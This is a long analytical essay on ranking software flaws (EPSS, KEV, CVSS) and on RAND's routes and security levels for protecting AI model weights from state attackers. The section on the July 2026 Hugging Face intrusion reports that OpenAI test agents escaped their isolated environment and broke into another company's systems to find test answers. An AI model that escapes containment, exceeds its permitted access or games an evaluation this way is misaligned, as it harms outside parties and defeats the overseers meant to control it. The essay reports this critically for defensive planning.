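A flaw's EPSS score is the same whether or not a government has targeted the company. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, a response to security advice from the AI lab Anthropic, says that EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's environment.

Hellsten and colleagues ran into this when they scored flaws on their model of the Ukrainian power network. Equipment in substations had very low EPSS scores, which they explain by the difficulty of making money from attacks on it. To get more informative numbers, they stretched the 30-day forecast to a year:

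- yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

A score of 0.1% becomes about 1.2% when extended over a year, under the naive assumption that the score stays constant. Extending the forecast also doesn't change whose attacks it covers. Attackers with little interest in money may still want to break into a substation, as the 2015 attack suggests.

Better forecasts of CVEs might not have prevented that attack either. According to RAND, the attackers sent fraudulent emails to a power company's staff and then collected login credentials from inside its network.

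A lab's closest equivalent to substation equipment is probably the specialised software and hardware it uses to train models. Nevo calls machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, and says that the firmware (built-in software) of AI chips usually goes unaudited. Criminals have little reason to study a product that only a few dozen companies run, so its flaws will tend to have low EPSS scores, even though a government that wants model weights might study it closely.

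### Flaws without a score

The lack of scores for zero-days matters more if states have many of them, but states don't disclose how many they have. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider discovering it. Individual zero-days sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, which many attackers can afford.

States can also acquire zero-days in bulk. Chinese law requires researchers to report new flaws to the government, and RAND cites reports that China uses this information in attacks. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for its own use. Nevo adds that a capable attacker could get a steady supply of zero-days by breaking into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software makers.

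Which defences a company can rely on depends on how many zero-days the attacker has. Two layers of defence and good monitoring software may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can use some against the monitoring software and others against each layer.

All four premises are sound, although the one about undetected attacks is hard to measure. They support the conclusion that a low EPSS score, which suggests that mass attackers won't use a flaw soon, is weak evidence about what a government might do. They don't show that exploit prediction fails against states. A high score is still a useful warning, because governments can use the same flaws as criminals, and there is good evidence that they do.

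### State campaigns that used old flaws

The best-documented example is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that the security industry calls Salt Typhoon, which targeted telephone and internet companies, among others. The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries co-wrote or endorsed. It reports that the attackers had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day.

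The agencies single out five flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the flaws dates from 2018, about three years before the earliest activity they attribute to the campaign. Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025) quotes an FBI official as saying the campaign spanned more than 80 countries and over 600 companies.

Salt Typhoon is also the kind of state campaign that sensors can detect. NSA, CISA and FBI say the attackers often exploited large numbers of internet-facing devices at once. They might attack a device whose owner didn't interest them and use it as a route into another network. Such attackers could therefore break into a lab that wasn't their target, and a supplier's neglected router could put the lab at risk.

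Russian intelligence has used an even older flaw. Anomali, a company that sells threat intelligence, describes a July 2026 warning from the FBI, CISA and NSA about a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. The unit was scanning for poorly configured routers worldwide and exploiting two flaws in Cisco products. One was the 2018 flaw that Salt Typhoon used, and the other dated from 2008. CISA had added the 2008 flaw to KEV with a deadline of 16 July 2026, so a team that fixed only what KEV required could have left it open until then.

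These warnings probably overstate how much states rely on known flaws. Governments can only describe campaigns that somebody has discovered, and a campaign that attacks thousands of routers with a familiar exploit is easier to discover than one that uses a zero-day against a single company. NSA, CISA and FBI also call the attackers' method of entry a "critical information gap", so investigators may have missed zero-days in intrusions they couldn't fully reconstruct.

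The victims' weaknesses also affected the result. A group that can enter a telephone company through a flaw from 2018 has no reason to use a better exploit there. Its success with old flaws shows that it doesn't always need zero-days, but it may still have some to use against a lab that has installed every patch.

### How many zero-days investigators attribute to states

Google's researchers know of 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They linked fewer than half of the 2025 cases to a particular kind of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives the numbers for surveillance companies and state groups, and Charrier and colleagues give the number for criminals:

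| Confirmed or likely user | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance companies and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Groups seeking money | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

State espionage groups account for 15 of the 42 attributed cases (36%), and groups linked to China account for at least 10 of those 15. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance companies than to state espionage groups. But governments are the main customers of such companies, so the change may reflect where states get their zero-days more than how many they use. State espionage groups and surveillance companies together account for 33 of the 42 cases (79%).

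The count of fifteen, small beside the 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025, includes only the zero-days that somebody caught. Google's researchers suspect that attackers have become better at hiding, which could explain part of a fall in detected attacks on web browsers. If zero-days still stay secret for a median of five years, many of those in use in 2025 won't become public until about 2030 or later.

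The figures are more useful for showing which products states attack. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security equipment, and Salt Typhoon used known flaws in the same kind of product. A lab can't score an undiscovered flaw in its firewall, but it has good reason to treat the firewall as a likely target and to install any new patch for it quickly, whatever the EPSS score.

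Patching speed matters because zero-days don't stay exclusive to the attackers who first use them. All 90 zero-days now have patches, so they have become n-days. Charrier and colleagues report that more and more Chinese espionage groups exploit flaws soon after disclosure, which suggests that the groups share exploits.

Some state attackers may also be stealing information that helps them find new flaws to exploit. In one 2025 campaign, spies linked to China took technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Google's researchers warn that this could help the spies discover flaws in those companies' products and so endanger their customers, who could include an AI lab that buys its network equipment from one of them.

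### Models trained on one organisation's data

One proposed remedy for the limits of a worldwide forecast is to train a model on a single organisation's data. Empirical Security sells "Local Models", which use data on a customer's machines, applications, defences, monitoring records and past repairs to predict what attackers will exploit there. The company admits that "we may be biased" and says it sees nobody else working on the problem. Its post contains no test results.

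*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a method that starts with each flaw's EPSS score, the machines that have the flaw, and the defences that protect those machines. The organisation's own experts then estimate how often each defence prevents exploitation. The method combines their estimates into a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible success rate is. Before the experts are surveyed, the default is Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

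The usual way to update a beta distribution is to add the number of successes to its first parameter and the number of failures to its second. Suppose a lab starts from Beta(1,1) and sees a defence stop ten attacks out of ten. The distribution becomes Beta(11,1), with an average of 11 ÷ 12, or 92%, which leaves an estimated 8% chance that the defence fails. If a flaw's EPSS probability is 10%, the lab might then estimate the risk on protected machines at 10% × 8%, or 0.8%.

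For a lab worried about states, this calculation has two faults. It starts from the EPSS score, and allowing for defences can only lower that score, so a flaw that criminals ignore will still look safe. The lab also learns only from attacks it notices, so the better spies are at hiding, the more it will overrate its defences. For example, if spies had got past the same defence twice undetected, the correct distribution would be Beta(11,3), with an average of 79%.

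Local data do help a lab record which machines an intruder can reach and which of them lead to the weights. That record is useful whoever the attacker is, and it doesn't depend on anyone having detected an attack. A lab could use it to set priorities without any forecast.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

Software flaws are only some of the weaknesses a state can use. RAND's 38 routes to model weights fall into nine categories. For each route, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), would succeed:

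- 1 means a chance of up to 20%
- 2 means 20% to 40%
- 3 means 40% to 60%
- 4 means 60% to 80%
- 5 means more than 80%

An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other routes to finish the theft. The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with only common defences, plus any specific defence the route has to overcome. They also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. If a class contains very different attackers, the rating is for the one best able to use that route.

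The table shows how many routes in each category are rated 4 or 5. No route is rated that high for amateurs. RAND puts known flaws and zero-days in one category, but the table separates them because CVE rankings cover only known flaws.

| Category | Routes | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code: known flaws | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Running unauthorised code: zero-days | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
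| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system, for example through a less secure copy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
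| People, for example through bribery or planted employees | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All routes | 38 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Only two of the 38 routes are defined by a known software flaw, while 19 concern credentials, people, suppliers or physical access. Known flaws can still help an attacker use some of the other routes. RAND lists the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, under credentials, but the attackers captured an employee's password through a flaw in software on the employee's personal computer. Two is therefore the minimum number of routes that a CVE ranking could cover, but even a generous count would leave out most of the 38.

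Known flaws matter out of proportion to their number because almost anyone can use them. RAND scores attacks on unpatched software 3 for amateurs, 4 for OC2 and OC3, and 5 for both classes of state operation. Tricking employees and using credentials left exposed are the only other routes that score at least 3 for amateurs.

None of the routes that set states apart is an ordinary software flaw. Nine routes (eight, according to RAND's text) get a 1 for the three weaker classes and a higher rating for at least one of the state classes, OC4 and OC5. Planting a job candidate, for example, gets a 1 for every class up to OC3, a 3 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5. The other routes include armed break-ins and secretly weakened security products.

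RAND's later study, on the theft of research ideas, had a different result for human routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered them highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can give away an idea in conversation but not a weight file, so weights are better protected than ideas against careless talk, but not against a bribed employee with access to the files.

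### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings come from expert judgement, since nobody has enough data to calculate them. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat experts, 32 people in all. They gave estimates, commented on RAND's draft ratings, and discussed them in workshops. Some offered only ranges or comments, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded any claim that conflicted with known cases.

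Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, so some ratings may rest on a few opinions. They agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence, and what states can do, so the ratings that matter most to a lab worried about governments are the least certain.

RAND thought the ratings were more likely to be too low than too high, since states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. The ratings also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven routes, including all five that are specific to AI, as likely to change very quickly.

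### What patching takes away from a state

Even perfect patching would fully close only one of the 38 routes, the use of flaws that have a fix. The other route based on known flaws uses those for which the maker has issued no fix or only a partial one. A lab can use a ranking to decide whether to watch or disconnect a machine with such a flaw, but it cannot fully patch it.

If a lab closed that one route and changed nothing else, the number of routes rated 4 or 5 would fall from two to one for OC2 attackers, from 18 to 17 for OC4 and from 29 to 28 for OC5. This count gives every route equal weight, although some matter more than others. Salt Typhoon entered hundreds of companies largely through known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so a state may lose a favourite route when a lab patches well, though it would still have many others.

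Given the evidence on state attackers, flaws on KEV, flaws with high EPSS scores and old flaws in edge devices still belong near the top of the patch list. But on a machine that leads to the weights, a low EPSS score is a poor reason to delay a patch, because the score mostly reflects attackers who have no particular interest in that machine.

Good patching forces a state to use a zero-day, bribe an employee or break into a supplier, which can each cost more or carry a greater risk of exposure than exploiting a known vulnerability. A state with only a few zero-days may not want to risk revealing one, but RAND points out that for a state with a large stock, another attack costs far less than the market price of an exploit suggests. Patching is therefore more likely to discourage a leading state's standard operations than the few it cares about most.

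## How AI-assisted attackers change the ranking problem

AI models can now do parts of an attack that used to require skilled people, so attackers of every class can do more with the same budget. They can turn a patch into an exploit sooner, which leaves a security team less time to act on its ranking. AI tools also find more flaws, so the team has more fixes to rank. AI agents can carry out long attacks without human direction, and these attacks may use weaknesses the team hasn't listed.

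### From patch to exploit

An attacker can work out what flaw a patch fixed by comparing the program's old and new versions. People need skill and time to do this, but AI models can now do much of the work.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on the Firefox browser for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, used these fixes to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test, so it harmed nobody, but Firefox has more than 200 million users.

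Users can't install a fix until the update arrives, so until then an exploit of this kind is about as useful as a zero-day. RAND found that zero-days sell for at least $10,000, while it assigned amateurs a budget of $1,000. A ranking of CVEs may not help during this gap, because a flaw often has no public entry until the update comes out.

Google's threat researchers have also seen real attackers exploit more flaws, with 141 in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). They attribute the increase to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups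 had joined by the seventh day.

Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published exploit code than to search for new flaws. This is a plausible explanation for the speed, but the count doesn't show how many of the 141 exploits involved AI.

### What the time-to-exploit figures measure

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure, or its patch, and the first known attack. Four recent figures range from minus one day to nine months, mostly because the sources measure from or to different events. Three come from security companies: VulnCheck (reported in Energy Central's *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025*), Qualys (in IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure*, 2026), and Rapid7 (in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). In *The vulnerability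 that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) calculated the fourth from 1,656 flaws on KEV.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, January to March 2025 | CVE disclosure | Exploitation | 28.3% within a day |
| Qualys, April 2026 | Public disclosure | Exploitation | Average of minus one day |
| Rapid7, July to September 2026 | Disclosure | Start of exploitation | 71% within a week |
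| Heaton, August 2026 | CVE publication | Listing on KEV | Median of 272 days |

The average can be minus one day even if attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure. Suppose they exploit nine flaws ten days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 100 days before. The average is (9 × 10 − 100) ÷ 10, or −1 day, although the team had ten days to fix nine of the ten. A few zero-days exploited long before disclosure can lower the average a lot, and faster patching wouldn't have stopped those attacks.

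Heaton's median, by contrast, overstates how long a team has to install a patch. KEV dates only from 2021 and includes older flaws, so one that attackers first used in 2015 could count as having taken six years or more. The breakdown behind the median is more useful. CISA listed 23% of the flaws before publication or within a week of it, and 47% over a year after it, so a team that watches only new flaws will miss many that matter.

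Rapid7's figure is probably the most relevant for setting a patching deadline. Like the others, though, it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. According to Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, attackers exploited 2.7% of flaws with a Critical CVSS score and 0.92% of those rated High within 90 days of publication.

These figures can't show how much AI has shortened the interval, because no two of them use the same definition at different dates. Attackers were already quick in early 2025, when VulnCheck found that more than a quarter of exploited flaws were under attack within a day.

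Whatever the cause, some ranking data takes more than a week to arrive. Tenable found that CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025 took an average of 15 days to appear in NIST's database, the main source for a number of scanning tools. If most exploited flaws come under attack within a week, a team that waits for such a tool will often learn of a flaw after the attacks have begun.

### Project Glasswing and the growing list

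In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of critical flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a guide from an industry body. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected companies, infrastructure providers and open-source developers early access to the model, so that they could repair their own products before attackers had anything similar. The guide, published in May, gives several counts:

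| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 40 and growing | Software makers and open-source projects with early access |
| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found in the browser using the model |
| 3 | How many of those 271 warranted CVEs |
| 181 | Working Firefox exploits that the model produced in Anthropic's laboratory |
| 2 | Working exploits from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, under the same conditions |

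A count of flaws is a poor measure of a security team's workload. Only three of the 271 Firefox flaws warranted catalogue entries, and a team that installs an update gets every fix in it without having to rank them. The jump from 2 exploits to 181 is more worrying, because it suggests that the skill to exploit flaws is becoming easier to obtain, along with the skill to find them.

Most of the flaws AI has found are still unpublished. Michael Roytman, chief technology officer of Empirical Security, wrote in an essay for O'Reilly that less than 1% had been disclosed, by the developers' own count. He added that Anthropic was telling security teams to plan for ten times as many findings over the next two years. Each fix will also give attackers a patch to study.

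The public catalogue has grown quickly as well. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. In September, experts expected about 96,000 new CVEs for the whole year, but the total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Empirical Security counted 1,408 CVEs in a single monthly release from Microsoft, compared with 1,244 in all of 2025. In October so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October", a term that Lambert (2026) discusses in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

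Some of this growth reflects better record-keeping. Zero Day Clock points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and that many software makers routinely file entries for their own products.

Attackers can also use AI to find flaws that nobody else knows about. In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it may have prevented the attack.

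Such cases have not yet caused a visible surge in zero-days. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used Google's data to project about 88 exploited zero-days for 2026, close to the 90 in 2025. One explanation, from Sanabria (2026) in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is that years-old flaws still work well enough for opportunistic attackers, who avoid extra work unless forced to do it. That is less reassuring for a lab that has patched its old flaws and whose weights a particular attacker wants.

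### Long attacks without people

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one of the most demanding tests so far of whether a model can break into a network by itself. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier ones, and did not plant a route to success. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

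GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. This is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Good monitoring might have caught them in a real company. But as recently as April, the institute reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre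 responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the gap has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new test networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.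 If the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models would reach the level of the two Astra models in the spring or early summer of 2027.

Attackers have already tried using AI to run real operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that argues for more US investment in AI for cyber offence and defence.

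These attacks make two weaknesses of the public scores more serious. CVSS rates flaws individually, but an agent that can work for hours has time to combine several that look minor. The Cloud Security Alliance lists combining flaws as one of the abilities that set Claude Mythos Preview apart. If AI also makes it easier to study the specialised software that labs use for training, criminals may start to target it, but the low EPSS scores of its flaws would rise only after sensors had recorded the attacks.

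### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that intruders had got into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents ran the attack from beginning to end and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site. It didn't yet know whose model was used in the attack.

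Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, identifies the main model as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also confirms that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

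Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and AI tools then helped its staff reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but its significance wasn't clear to the leaders who dealt with a related incident in early July. A frontier lab can therefore miss a serious intrusion into its own network for some time, even when the intruder isn't a spy trying to stay hidden.

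In general terms, the agents used previously unknown flaws, weaknesses in Hugging Face's own data pipeline, and stolen credentials. No public score could have ranked any of these in advance:

| Weakness | CVSS | EPSS | KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown flaws | No score until someone finds them | No score without a published CVE | Not eligible without a CVE |
| Weaknesses in the company's own pipeline | The company could score them itself, but only after finding them | No score | Not eligible |
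| Stolen credentials | Not a software flaw | Not a software flaw | Not a software flaw |

The first two rows overlap, because Hugging Face didn't know about the pipeline weaknesses either. OpenAI found flaws in another company's product and reported them to that company. Once such a flaw has a patch and a CVE, the public methods can help other users decide how urgently to install the fix, but that is too late for the first victim.

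OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes planned security measures that include network and access protections, tighter confinement of running code, better monitoring, and regular automated testing and repair. Of these, only testing and repair resembles the work that a vulnerability ranking supports. In its August statement, OpenAI also promised further controls on access to model weights.

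One incident can't show how common such attacks will become, and this one involved a model that outsiders didn't have. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had every reason to investigate it thoroughly. Hugging Face had published a 23-page report by the end of July, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI brought in outside investigators. Few intrusions are documented so fully in public, and nothing in the public record suggests that a better ranking of known flaws would have stopped the agents.

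### The dispute over EPSS

EPSS is trained on past attacks, so its predictions may become less accurate if AI changes which flaws attackers exploit. The Cloud Security Alliance argues more generally that current risk metrics weren't built for attackers who can exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, and that many may be out of date. One concern for EPSS is that its training data come from a period when attackers took longer to exploit flaws. Another is that public exploit code may be a weaker predictor of attacks when attackers can generate exploits on demand.

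Public exploit code used to be a very good warning sign. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7*, from about 2021, found that roughly a third of exploited flaws had public exploit code. Those flaws attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. Public code was also rare. Tenable found a published demonstration for only 2.6% of the 63,862 CVEs it studied.

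The signal depends on that rarity, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 200 of them:

| | Flaws with public code | Exploited flaws among them | Chance that a flaw with code is exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| AI writes code for most flaws | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |

Public code raises the chance of exploitation from the overall 2% to 40% in the first case, but only to 3% in the second. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a website that already uses publicly available models to create exploits for submitted CVEs. If attackers instead make their own exploits and keep them private, a dangerous flaw may have no public code.

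EPSS's developers can respond by retraining the model, and version 5 already uses data on how popular exploit code is as well as whether it exists. Popularity might still distinguish code that people use from code that a machine has generated for every new flaw, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

A May 2026 test by Empirical offers some evidence on the concern about old training data. Version 4 was more than a year old by then, and Claude Mythos Preview had already been announced, but version 4 still forecast the attacks that sensors record far better than guessing would have. Version 5 did better, but it had other improvements besides newer data. The test came before Black October and the release of the Astra models, so it can't show whether the scores are still reliable.

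In the O'Reilly essay, Roytman argues that the flood of flaws makes prediction more necessary, because deadlines based on severity worked only when few open flaws were rated critical. Those deadlines now make a team spend as much effort on a flaw rated 9.8 that nobody is exploiting as on a 7.5 under active attack. Roytman quotes the security researchers Dan Geer and Dave Aitel, who argue that flaws are abundant but the ability to use a particular flaw against a particular target is much rarer. If so, most newly discovered flaws will never matter to defenders, and a good forecast can pick out the few that will.

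This view suits a company that sells forecasts, but it is partly testable, because exploited flaws should become a smaller share of the total as the catalogue grows. Empirical says that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 while exploited flaws didn't keep pace. Zero Day Clock and Google provide counts from outside the company:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
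| New CVEs (Zero Day Clock) | About 49,000 | 57,883 | Up 77% |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited (Zero Day Clock) | 852 | 674 | Up 19% |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 | Up 67% |

Zero Day Clock's numbers support Roytman, since the lists of exploited flaws grew far more slowly than the CVE catalogue, but Google's much smaller count grew almost as fast as the catalogue. Both comparisons are rough. Wider access to CVE numbers inflates the catalogue's growth, so Zero Day Clock advises against dividing one of its counts by the other. Some flaws exploited in the summer may also not appear on the lists until months later.

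Even if a shrinking share of flaws is exploited, that shows only that teams need to rank fixes, not that EPSS ranks them well. It is also becoming harder to argue that exploits are scarce. GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, and the *FORGE* system had at least basic success with two thirds of the flaws it tried, regardless of their EPSS scores. If almost any flaw is cheap to exploit, the risk depends mostly on which targets attackers want, and a worldwide forecast like EPSS doesn't measure whether anyone wants a particular lab's weights.

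The sensors are weakest for some of the software that AI has been best at attacking. According to Zero Day Clock, internet-facing honeypots have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws on KEV. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems, and zero for those in Apple products. A honeypot waits for an attacker to connect to it, so it won't normally catch an exploit that needs someone to open a web page. EPSS also uses other sources, but honeypot data alone would give little warning of a wave of AI-made browser exploits.

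### Public flaws without a CVE record

EPSS can't score a flaw until its CVE record is published, and some flaws become widely known before then. MITRE's *RBP Reporting* form calls these cases "Reserved But Public". The organisation responsible has reserved a CVE number, and a security notice or similar source uses it publicly, but the record isn't available yet. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these numbers on 5 October 2026. Many have a public notice and a fix, and some have an exploit, but tools that rely on the CVE list miss all of them.

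This total is about 3% of the roughly 67,000 CVEs that CISA had counted for 2026 by late September. It is hard to say how fast the problem is growing. Jerry Gamblin, now Empirical's head of research, found 400 such numbers in a first search of GitHub in January, but Jericho (2026), in *Shadow, Ghost, and Phantasmawhatever Vulnerabilities*, criticised how he carried out the search. The two counts may not be comparable, and neither shows how many of the flaws attackers have used.

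The missing records weaken both the critics' proposed remedies for EPSS and Roytman's defence, because retraining a model or adding more attack data won't help with a flaw it is never given to score. The gap is small compared with the number of AI discoveries that nobody has published, but it is easier to close. If the maker has released a fix, a lab can install it without waiting for a CVE record, provided that someone reads the maker's security notices as well as a scanner's output.

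## Ranking protective measures by the attacker they stop

CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and KEV all start from known flaws. A lab can instead choose which attackers it wants to withstand and build the protective measures needed to stop them. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for this purpose, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number, from amateurs (OC1) at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) at SL5.

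RAND based its assignment of measures to levels partly on its ratings of the 38 routes to the weights. A measure against a route goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route, meaning they have more than a 20% chance of success. Even amateurs score above 1 for attacks on unpatched software, so patching begins at SL1. Only the two state classes score above 1 for planting a job candidate, so by this rule measures against planted employees begin at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with its experts to account for how measures interact and the need for backup defences.

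### From SL1 to SL5

SL1 is ordinary good security practice. The lab encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, asks staff for proof of identity besides a password, and installs software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. RAND advises labs at this level to rely on existing security products, because a lab that builds its own without investing much is more likely to add new flaws than to fix old ones.

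At SL2, which covers professional but opportunistic attackers, the lab keeps weights only on servers, not laptops. It prevents staff from making insecure copies, or regularly searches its network for them. Many later measures depend on this step, because the lab can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. Outside specialists test the defences, and staff log in with physical security keys. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at this level.

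SL2 also shortens the deadlines for security updates to about seven days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems, the machines that run the live service. These deadlines now look slow, given Rapid7's finding that most exploited flaws are attacked within a week of disclosure. RAND expects the security team to deal with top-priority flaws promptly, and KEV and EPSS can help the team decide which production updates can't wait three weeks.

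SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The lab stores the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and researchers can't make their own copies. Even authorised users reach the weights only through restricted interfaces, which let them use a model without reading the whole file. A service for customers, for example, might accept and return only text. The lab also gives fewer people access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and has staff watch for unusual behaviour. These measures also help against outsiders, because an intruder who logs in with an employee's password looks like that employee.

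SL3 is also meant to shrink the "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker can reach and try to break. This shortens the patch list, because once the lab removes a program from the machines that hold the weights, it no longer has to rank that program's flaws on those machines.

SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading states. Such attackers may have many zero-days, so RAND's measures at this level don't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The lab isolates the stored weights and uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights while the model runs.

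The lab also installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If a device held all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying would take at least 23 days, which gives the lab a chance to notice. That limit would still let through roughly 170,000 words of text a second, so it would probably be easier to accommodate when answering questions in text than in research that moves large files. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

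At SL5, the lab keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. It supervises everyone who enters and buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. Engineers mathematically verify that the design of key hardware does only what it should. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

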